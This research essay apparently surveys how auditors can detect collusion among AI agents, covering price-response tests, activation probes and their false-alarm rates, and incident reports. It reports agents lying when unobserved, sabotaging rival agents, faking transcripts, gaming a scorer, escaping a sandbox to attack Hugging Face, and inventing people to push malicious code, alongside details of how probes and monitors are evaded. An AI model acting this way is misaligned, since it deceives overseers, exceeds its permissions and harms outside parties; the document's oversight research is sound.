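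Self-reports were much less reliable. In a follow-up with four newer models, Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted one of the secret tools whether they had done so. They told some agents that an observer could check the record of the decision, and others that the observer would see only their answer. Agents falsely denied accepting the tool in 72 of 456 cases, almost all of them when told that nobody could check. Claude Sonnet 5 always lied in that situation, even when admitting it carried no penalty, while Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes denied accepting the secret tools but never denied accepting fair ones.

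This is a problem for the "attributed goal" field in a log, because an auditor can't compare it with any other record. When A fills it in, A is in the same position as the agents that believed nobody could check their answers.

### Does "the rival will match my price" show collusion?

An agent's written prediction that a rival will follow its price does not on its own show collusion, because ordinary competitors also follow each other's prices. Under Fish and colleagues' demand formula, if one seller cuts its price by 0.10 from the competitive level, the other earns the most in that round by cutting its own by about 0.04. A competitive seller could therefore correctly write "the rival will partly match my price."

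The same problem affects tests of how sellers respond to each other. Fish and colleagues found that after a rival cut its price by 0.10, the profit-focused agents set their next price about 0.01 lower, and that agents with the other instructions responded less. They read this as a sign of reward and punishment, although competition alone would justify a larger response. In Garra's replication, the agents with the lower prices responded more strongly to their rivals, so the strength of the response doesn't reliably indicate collusion.

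An auditor would learn more from changing the entry and rerunning the decision. Suppose a seller charges 1.92, and the auditor replaces "the rival will match any price cut from the next round on" with "the rival will keep its price at 1.92 whatever happens". A seller that considers only the current round should charge the same either way. If the seller lowers its price to 1.66, its high price depended on the retaliation it expected, as in tacit collusion.

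The auditor could also control a test seller and cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60. The other seller's best competitive reply is about 1.53. Dropping to 1.40 would cost that seller money in that round, so it looks more like punishment, particularly if the seller stays at 1.40 after the test seller returns to 1.92. An isolated low price could still be a mistake or an experiment, so the auditor would have to repeat the test. Lee and Park also propose confronting agents with hypothetical moves by competitors, but warn that this takes a lot of computing and may fail if agents recognise the test.

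Both tests need the competitive price as a benchmark. In the simulations, researchers know that it is 1.47. In a real market, the auditor would have to estimate it from costs and demand, and a seller with rising costs could be mistaken for a colluding one.

None of this separates tacit collusion from an actual agreement, a distinction that matters in competition law. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know where the expectation came from, such as watching prices, a private message or instructions that both sellers received. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had an LLM repeatedly improve the instructions shared by two competing sellers. After three rounds, the sellers coordinated more stably, and the instructions contained readable advice on keeping steady price differences and avoiding ties. Anyone investigating those sellers should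 have started with the instructions, because the strategy was there before either agent had formed a view of the other.

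## Detecting collusion from model internals

An auditor could run probes on A's and B's activations while they discuss an order, and ignore what they write about each other. This method doesn't depend on the agents putting a plan into words, and activations are harder to falsify than log entries. It requires access to the models' internals. According to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model.

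*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reported that probes of model internals detected collusion near-perfectly in some settings. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) then found that such probes respond mostly to the instruction to collude and much less to the agent's decision to follow it.

### From activations to a group score

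In one of Rose and colleagues' training scenarios, a hospital committee of four agents decides whether a schoolteacher or a retired executive should get a liver. The medical evidence slightly favours the teacher. Two of the agents have secret instructions to push for the executive because the hospital's largest donor wants that outcome. These two agree in private on how to argue. All four then discuss the case for three rounds and vote.

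The researchers' framework, HELIOS, turns such episodes into a detector in four steps:

1. They ran 50 scenarios twice, once with two colluders and once with four honest agents. They kept only the 36 collusive runs in which the pair visibly coordinated and both voted for their target.
2. They recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, from layers in the middle of the model.
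3. They trained a probe to separate the colluders from the honest agents in the same runs. The probe amounts to a direction **d** among the activations. An agent with activations **z** gets the score *s* = **z** · **d**, and a higher score means that it looks more like a colluder.
4. They combined the agents' scores into one score for the group, which raises an alarm above some threshold.

The researchers tried five ways of combining the agents' probe scores. The simplest takes the highest score in the group. Another, the Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, the highest score is 2.1 and the split is 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0. If they score 2.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the highest is still 2.1, but the split falls to 1.05 because only one agent stands out. Two other methods train a further classifier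 on the group, and the fifth measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the probe.

### Why an unknown coalition is hard to detect

If the auditor suspected A and B in particular, and knew how the scores of honest and colluding agents are distributed, the best test would be a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the observed scores if A and B are colluding by the probability of those scores if everyone is honest. Without suspects, the auditor has to consider every possible group of two or more agents. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 such groups, which is 11 for four agents and 1,048,555 for twenty.

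The best way to combine the scores also depends on how many agents are colluding and how much collusion raises each one's score, which the auditor doesn't know. Suppose twenty honest agents would have scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the twenty would typically be about 1.9. If collusion raises one agent's score to 3, an auditor who checks the highest score will probably notice, but one who checks only the average will probably miss it, because the average rises by only about 0.15, which is well within the noise. If collusion instead raises ten agents' scores by 1 each, the average rises by 0.5, more than twice its standard error, but the highest score may look normal. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every coalition, and think there probably isn't one.

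Mohsin and Rahman use a statistic that doesn't require the size of the coalition in advance. For a suspected group *C*, it is

S(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/size of *C* + 1/number of other agents).

The detector picks the group with the highest value. If four agents have scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, the best value is 1.39 for one suspect, 2.0 for two and 1.50 for three, so it flags the two agents with the highest scores. The best group of any given size always consists of the highest-scoring agents, so with twenty agents the detector has to check only 19 groups instead of a million. This makes the search manageable, but the accuracy of the result still depends on the scores.

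If an auditor watches a team for months, a detector that checks every order will eventually raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a standard solution, though they haven't tested it on collusion. The auditor starts with a value of 1 and, after each order, multiplies it by how much more likely that order's scores are under collusion than under honesty. The alarm goes off when the value reaches 100. If everyone is honest, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1%. If the scores on each order are three times as likely under collusion, the value is 81 after four orders and 243 after five, so the alarm goes off at the fifth. The 1% limit holds only if the auditor has the right distribution of scores for honest agents.

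### Near-perfect scores on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on the committees, then tested them without retraining on the other two parts of their benchmark, NARCBench. One part, TRANSFER, covers six other kinds of work, such as code review, stock analysis and news reporting. The other, STEGO, has blackjack games in which one player counts cards and secretly tells a teammate, through ordinary table talk, when to bet more. Each pair agrees on a new code before play, so no fixed list of suspicious words would catch every pair.

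| Model | TRANSFER, best of five methods | Blackjack, best of five | Blackjack, worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The probes detected collusion in blackjack with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Blackjack is very different from a committee, and the collusion is hidden in small talk, yet the probes detected it more easily than the collusion in TRANSFER. But these figures are for the best method on each model, and an auditor would have to choose a method before knowing which games were collusive. For GPT-OSS, only the method that compares the agents' activations with one another reached 0.99, and the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.77. That method may have detected a difference in instructions rather than collusion. In honest games all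 four players have the same kind of instructions, but in collusive games two of them don't, which could change how similar their activations are whatever the players do.

On TRANSFER, the best method for Llama caught 38% of collusive episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate. This figure is rough because TRANSFER has only 36 honest episodes, so a 1% rate means no false alarms. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger teams. With Qwen3 and eight agents, two of them colluding, the best AUROC on TRANSFER fell to 0.64, although the blackjack scores stayed near 1.00.

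Monitors that read only the table talk did worse than the probes unless they were shown examples of the same kind of collusion. Qwen3 flagged one of the 20 collusive games and none of the honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not. When the researchers showed Claude examples from the committees, roughly what the probes had been trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games with no false alarms. With examples of blackjack collusion, it caught all 20, also with no false alarms. The text therefore contained enough evidence to identify every collusive game, but the monitor needed examples of that particular kind of collusion to do so.

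### Collusion that nobody instructed

Agents in a real company may collude without being instructed to. To test this, Rose and colleagues had two agents check each other's work over ten rounds, with a fault that stopped them from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. The probes transferred only partially to this setting. One method reached an AUROC of 0.73 and another 0.64, while the other three were at chance.

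The agents put collusive reasoning into words in only two of the 229 rounds, so a text monitor would have had little evidence of collusion. But the researchers can't tell how many approvals were deliberate and how many were poor judgement. If many were mistakes, a good collusion probe should not have flagged them.

Mohsin and Rahman applied their strongest probe to published episodes in which agents had colluded openly without being told to. The probe's AUROC was 0.50, while a simple classifier that counts words reached 0.89. For collusion that agents discuss openly, reading their messages is the better method.

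### Instruction or decision?

Every colluder in Rose and colleagues' training data had an instruction to collude and followed it, and no honest agent had one. A probe could therefore succeed just by recognising the instruction. To guard against this, the researchers varied the wording and put the instruction only in the agent's standing instructions, not in the prompts for the public discussion. But the model still processes its standing instructions whenever it writes a message. The researchers also trained a probe to tell one random half of the honest agents from the other half, and it failed. This shows that the method doesn't find differences where there are none, but since neither half had an instruction to collude, it doesn't show whether the main probe detects collusion or just the instruction.

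Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark has 2,500 committee episodes with three to eight agents each, all running on Qwen3 14B, a small open-weight model. Besides colluders, it includes refusers, which received the colluders' instruction and private invitation word for word, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to take part. It also includes agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons and agents that openly preferred the target option.

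A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.46, about chance level. The researchers also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of the honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents without special instructions. In the purchasing case, C would look as guilty as A if someone had asked both to favour X and C had refused.

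Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, whose negative examples included refusers and honest coordinators. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but it could have done so by checking for the sentence about refusing. When they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less in other settings, to 0.75 on code review and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models, so the instruction accounted for most, but not all, of the signal. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe had never seen contexts without the instruction.

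A further comparison avoids this complication. Some agents instructed to collude made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the agents acted on the instruction. An auditor who treated each alarm as proof of misconduct would often accuse agents that had done nothing.

### Scoring after the vote

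The timing of the test can also inflate a detector's score. Mohsin and Rahman counted an attempt as successful only if every colluder voted for the target. After the vote, a rule that only looked for votes for the target, with no access to any model, could therefore detect successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, it caught nothing because there were no votes to check. Two LLM monitors that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

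Mohsin and Rahman say that the committee results on NARCBench have this flaw. Rose and colleagues describe the timing of their recordings in two different ways, so it is unclear how much the flaw affected those results. Scoring before the vote is also more useful to a company, because the company can still stop the order.

The researchers also asked how much collusion could be detected from the public discussion alone. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even a detector given the option each agent had supported in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the strong probe caught 86%. The probe's advantage came largely from private instructions that weren't available to the text monitors. If the company can inspect its agents' instructions, it should do so first. A probe that detects instructions is more useful when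 the company can't see them, for example because an attacker has hidden one in a document that A reads.

### Free choices and goals trained into the weights

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. All of them had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups couldn't rely on the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman call this the decision probe.

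They also tested agents with no instruction to collude. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. In committees where no prompt mentioned collusion, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time in a pilot, and the second never did.

| Agents compared | What differs between them | AUROC, strong probe | AUROC, decision probe |
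|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | The sentence about refusing, the goal and the decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same agents, without the instruction and private messages | Only what they wrote in public | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | The decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Copies trained on colluders' and on honest replies | The weights, the goal and the decision | 0.995 | 0.93 |

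The decision probe kept more of its accuracy when the instruction was removed, so the activations seem to contain information about the agent's choice. But the probe may be detecting something closer to private agreement than to intent to deceive the group, since its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly. Training the probe on more examples didn't improve it.

The 0.995 result is impressive because there was no instruction for the probe to recognise. It also suggests that the probes detect more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from. Alternatively, training on colluders' replies may have left some trace in the weights, such as a tone, and the probe may be responding to that.

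The result is also less useful in practice than the AUROC suggests, because AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm threshold set in one setting works in another. With the threshold from the earlier episodes, the strong probe flagged every committee with a collusive copy, but also 21% of those with the honestly trained copy and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive committees.

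The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the probe detects. When they removed the strong probe's direction from the colluders' activations, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction made no real difference. But adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. What the probe detects seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it alone.

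### What probes for single models add

The same question arises in research on deception by single models. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told when the scenario gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the uninstructed lies detected the instructed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, while a probe trained on the instructed lies detected the uninstructed ones with an AUROC of 0.918. Probes trained on instructed deception were much worse at distinguishing types of deception, recognising only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

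This is more encouraging than the collusion results, and it suggests that auditors should train probes on uninstructed cases where they can get them. But these probes analyzed the answer as the model wrote it. Just before the model began to answer, even a probe trained on uninstructed deception reached only 0.60. A probe might therefore catch A while it is lying to C about Y's deliveries but give little warning beforehand. If A and B collude without lying, the probe may not detect it.

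### How many alarms would be real

The best version of Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is collusive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.001 × 0.45 / (0.001 × 0.45 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.043,

or about 4%. In 100,000 orders, 100 would be collusive. The probe would catch 45 of them, miss 55 and raise 999 false alarms. With a stricter threshold that allows a 0.1% false-alarm rate, recall falls to 24%. The auditor would then get 24 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 19% would be real, but 76 collusive orders would go unnoticed. At the 1% setting, about one order in 46 would have to be collusive before half the alarms were real.

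Repeated alarms about the same agents would be stronger evidence than a single alarm. If one team in 1,000 colludes on every order, and errors on different orders are independent, alarms on two orders raise the probability of collusion to about 67%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because two honest agents that coordinate in private on every order could set off the same false alarm every time.

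The false-alarm rate may also be higher in a new setting. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their strong probe from committees to code review without changing the threshold, the rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, and in the opposite direction it rose to 4%. At 4%, with recall still at 45%, only about 1% of alarms would be real. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in lie detectors for single models, where a mismatch between the training data and the task could raise false alarms to impractical levels. A company can reset the threshold using its own honest orders, if it knows which ones are honest.

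Agents that know about the probe are harder to catch. With a fixed threshold, the strong probe's recall fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers told all the agents about the monitoring, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to evade the probe would be a harder test, but this experiment included none.

At these rates, an alarm can justify further investigation but is not enough to accuse the agents of collusion. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly use their detectors to decide which answers to send to a more expensive reviewer. The purchasing company could hold a flagged order, read the agents' private messages and, as COLOSSEUM does, compare the outcome with what an honest team would have achieved.

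### What a probe for another agent's goals would need

These probes detect a state of the agent itself that is linked to collusion, not a model of another agent's goals. If C is honest and has worked out that B favours X, a good collusion probe should give C a low score, even though C has the model of B that the auditor wants to see. A and B may both score high because they have the same instruction, even if neither represents the other's goals.

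The closest existing probes are those that Sobotka and colleagues used to decode opponents' cards and strategies in games, where the researchers knew the truth because they had dealt the cards. Examples with trustworthy labels are harder to find for goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that even deception detectors lack such examples. A model told to deceive may only be playing a role, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes instead of making it lie. As with the three versions of B, we can't tell what an agent believes from its actions unless we know its goal. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, but are much less sure what an LLM wants.

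To train a probe for C's view of B's goal, the auditor would need to know what C thinks B wants, which may differ from what B actually wants. The auditor therefore has to set B's goal in staged orders and also include orders in which C has misleading evidence about that goal, for the same reason that the test with Sally's marble needs a false belief. If B is honest but C has seen a forged message suggesting that B favours X, the correct label is "C thinks B favours X".

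Even then, the auditor can't assume that C believed the evidence. The auditor can check by giving C a known goal and seeing what it does. In the earlier referral example, letting an order through costs the company 7,000 if B votes for X. An agent that wants the lowest cost should pay 3,500 for a referral only if it puts the chance of that vote above 50%, and 6,300 only if it puts it above 90%. If C pays the lower price but refuses the higher one, its choices suggest that it puts the chance between 50% and 90%. That gives the auditor a label for what C expects B to do. If only a biased agent would choose X on those orders, it is also a rough label for the goal C attributes to B. The label will sometimes be wrong, since agents don't always act on their beliefs.

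The auditor would also need two controls like those of Mohsin and Rahman. Some orders should give C the same evidence but lead it to different conclusions, because otherwise the probe may just detect the evidence in C's prompt. In other orders, the agent's own goal should differ from the one it attributes to B, or the probe may instead detect that the agent itself favours X.

There may also be nothing for such a probe to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without representing it internally, because each move comes from a fresh search. C might likewise respond sensibly to B's votes without any single state that stands for "B favours X".

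A mandatory log would give the auditor thousands of entries about B's goals to use as labels, with far less work than staging orders. But a probe trained on them would learn to predict what agents *write* about B, including any false entries from A.

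## Coordination failures in simulations and real incidents

Explicit models of other agents should be easiest to trust when honest agents fail to coordinate, because those agents have no reason to falsify their models.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes simulations with the company's Claude models. In one, researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite a Python program, each in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could access, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

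Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own programs as another agent's. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and others in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage, left written apologies and asked for a person to step in.

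With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but its agents often locked the others out before making peace. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

Anthropic suspects that the two older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. With made-up numbers, it's easy to see how considering them could help. Suppose one agent finds that somebody has replaced its Rust version of the program with a working version in Go. It thinks a saboteur and a colleague with different instructions are equally likely. A saboteur would go to the trouble of writing a working Go version one time in ten, and a colleague with instructions to use Go would do so eight times in ten. The probability of a saboteur should then fall from 50% to

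0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11.

An agent's actions become less useful as evidence of its goals once agents are in conflict, because a cooperative agent defending its work will shut down processes just as a saboteur would. DeepSeek had a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where its own defections made a cooperative opponent look hostile.

The researchers didn't test their explanation by making agents write down what the others wanted. One of the reasoning traces they published also complicates it. Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. It must have worked out that the rival was protecting a TypeScript version. A log entry recording the rival's goal would have been correct, and the agent would have used it to fight more effectively. Perhaps the older models lacked a willingness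 to stop and ask, which Anthropic also discusses.

An experiment could separate these explanations. One group of agents would write nothing extra, a second would write about their own progress before each major step, and a third would write what they thought the other agents had been told to do. If truces became more common only in the third group, the explicit models would explain the increase. If they also became more common in the second, pausing to write would be enough to cause an increase.

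None of these agents kept a log of the others' goals, so we can only infer what one would have shown. At first, the agents would probably have recorded that somebody was sabotaging the work. In the episodes that ended in a truce, they would later have recorded something like "has instructions to use Go". Someone reading the logs the next day would have learned why the machine was wrecked, but to prevent the damage, a program would have had to compare the three logs as the agents wrote them.

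Comparing the three sets of instructions before the agents started would have been a much simpler check and would have revealed the conflict at once. This works if one company runs all three agents. If they belong to three companies, nobody may be able to see all the instructions, and each agent's representation of the others may be the best record available.

Truces need auditing too. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their conflict with a contest between the three versions. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning trace included a warning against appearing to shop for metrics. The losers then gave up on what their users had asked for. An auditor who checked only whether the agents had stopped fighting would have counted this as a success. The incriminating evidence was the Rust agent's view of what the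 others would accept as neutral, which in this case its ordinary reasoning trace already contained.

### Trusting the wrong agent, or the wrong majority

Anthropic also tested whether agents could tell which of their sources were unreliable. In each episode, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying increased across episodes, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

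For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. The rule is a small explicit model of another agent, but it represents only the scout's reliability, not its goals. An auditor could keep the same tally for the purchasing agents by comparing A's claims about suppliers with the delivery records, without needing A or C to write anything.

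In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Suppose all four know that a contractor's bid is low, but only one knows that the contractor has lost its safety certificate. That agent has to realise that the others don't know this, tell them, and keep pressing the point if they have already made up their minds.

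Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Discussion among most of these models therefore usually led to the wrong answer.

An entry about the others' beliefs could help here. If C had to write "A and B don't know about the certificate", it would be more likely to tell them. But the company could also have each agent list the facts it holds before the discussion begins. That would reveal the certificate even if C didn't know what A and B knew, though it wouldn't ensure that A and B gave the fact enough weight.

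Copies of the same model can also fail by behaving too much alike. Agents that had to share a job queue and had no other way to coordinate flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent's best guess about the others would have been that they would do whatever it did, but few people would think to record that in a log about colleagues. In a simulated market, similar behaviour hurt customers. Sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and sellers without one matched each other's public prices to the penny.

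Anthropic concludes that all of its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong. The models often didn't act on this without prompting. Prompting them to think about other agents is therefore worth trying, and several research groups have done so.

### Does writing it down improve coordination?

In an early test using GPT-4, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) put three agents in a text game with five rooms and five bombs (*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*). The agents had to defuse each bomb by using coloured wire cutters in the right order, but each agent had only two of the three colours, so they had to work together. In some runs, the agents updated a written record of their beliefs after every observation.

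| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a written record |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to finish | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Actions that the game allowed | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct answers about its own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct answers about what a teammate knew | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct answers about what a teammate thought it knew | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The record helped a great deal, but it contained what each agent knew about the rooms and bombs, not the other agents' goals. The agents could remember only the rules and the previous two rounds, so the record probably worked mainly as extra memory, which current models need much less. The experiment also had only three trials. Li and colleagues suggested adding other agents' knowledge to the record as a next step.

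Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe CoBel-World, a system whose agents keep structured entries such as "Alice believes that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom". Each agent uses these entries to predict its partner's plan, and sends a message only if it expects a conflict, for example because both are about to search the same room.

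The researchers tested pairs of agents on household chores and on moving objects around a simulated house, with three different LLMs. Compared with the strongest rival system in each test, CoBel-World was 4–28% more efficient and used 64–79% fewer tokens (pieces of text) for messages. It also helped when only one agent used it. On the moving task, two agents with a rival system delivered 63% of the objects, a mixed pair 73%, and two CoBel-World agents 80%. So a company might benefit from giving its own agents such records even if it can't require its partners' agents to keep them.

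The most useful result for auditing comes from tests that changed or removed parts of the system. With GPT-4o, the full system needed 52 steps to finish the chores. It needed 55 when the entries were in ordinary prose instead of the structured format, and 68 without the part that updates beliefs and predicts what the partner will do. Rival systems needed about 60. Most of the benefit came from reasoning about beliefs and very little from the format, so a regulator could choose whichever format is easiest to audit without expecting much effect on performance. However, the tests don't show how much modeling the partner helped on its own, because the removed part also predicted the state of the house.

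CoBel-World also leaves auditors with fewer messages to examine, because agents that anticipate each other communicate less. This makes the belief entries more important as evidence, but they can be wrong. Wang and colleagues found cases in which the LLM made up a belief and the agent then acted on it.

The evidence for better coordination is encouraging, but it comes from cooperative games. The "Beliefs on Others" section in Kostka and Chudziak's simulated city had inconsistent effects. In the cooking game, using an estimate through a fixed rule usually helped more than writing the same estimate into the prompt. None of these experiments included agents given incompatible instructions.

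### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they used a shared server for software packages to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated well with each other, so this was a coordination failure only in the sense that OpenAI hadn't intended them to coordinate.

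OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

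Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found the board and asked for help. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

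A log of other agents' goals would probably have been easy to interpret. Each agent was supposed to be isolated, so the first entry about another agent would have shown that the isolation had failed. Later entries would have recorded who wanted what, since the agents stated their aims and requests openly on the board. But for the same reason, the log would have added little to the messages themselves.

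OpenAI also had people who could have read such a log, and they had already seen similar evidence:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the board.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had made the server crash, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and made changes, but OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

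The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until July 19, after the attack was over. The main problem therefore arose after people read the evidence. A required log would need a rule about who must act on an entry and how soon, such as "if an isolated agent mentions another agent, stop the run".

Simpler measures would probably have worked at least as well. OpenAI could have limited what agents could write to the server, or had a program search the server for messages. It also ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. One of these uses a second model to review risky actions. When OpenAI later applied this safeguard to records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The second model reviews what an agent is about to do and doesn't need the agent's representation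 of other agents.

### A false belief about the scorer

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, a mistake that a log of goals might have revealed. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but because of this belief they didn't simply submit those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got perfect marks straight away.

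Much of what followed was an attempt to fool a reader that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. An auditor could have learned almost everything from an entry such as "the scorer wants proof that I used the intended method, so I will make it look as if I did". A requirement that covered only other agents might have left the scorer out, so the rule would have to cover any system or person whose judgement the agent is trying to influence.

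The agents might not have written that entry honestly. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% faked the record of some of their actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts.

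But the agents showed little interest in changing their reasoning traces, where they often stated that they wanted to deceive the scorer. They seem to have falsified only what they expected the scorer to read. If so, a mandatory log would have been truthful only as long as the agents didn't think it affected their scores. The company would have to keep the log away from whatever grades the agents and store it where the agents couldn't edit it.

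The log would also have been hard to read. If each of 1,200 agents had written one entry about each of the others, it would have contained 1,438,800 entries. The investigators faced a similar amount of material and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, which cost about $400,000 over six days. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

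The agents' identities were also uncertain. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. A log entry about "B" is of little use if the auditor can't tell which agent B was, so any log of goals would first need reliable identities.

Knowing what the others wanted didn't restrain these agents. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. Their models of each other were accurate enough for hundreds of them to work together, and the failure was that they helped with the attack.

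Anderson also describes a case in which such models would have been wrong in the attacker's favor. In 2025, a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other Claude agents. If those agents had logged the directing agent's goal, they would probably have recorded an innocent one by mistake. To detect the campaign, an auditor would have needed a record of who assigned which task to whom.

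### Agents that recruited their successors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem the same month, in a test where it had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

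In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public notes offering to work with any other agent on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts.

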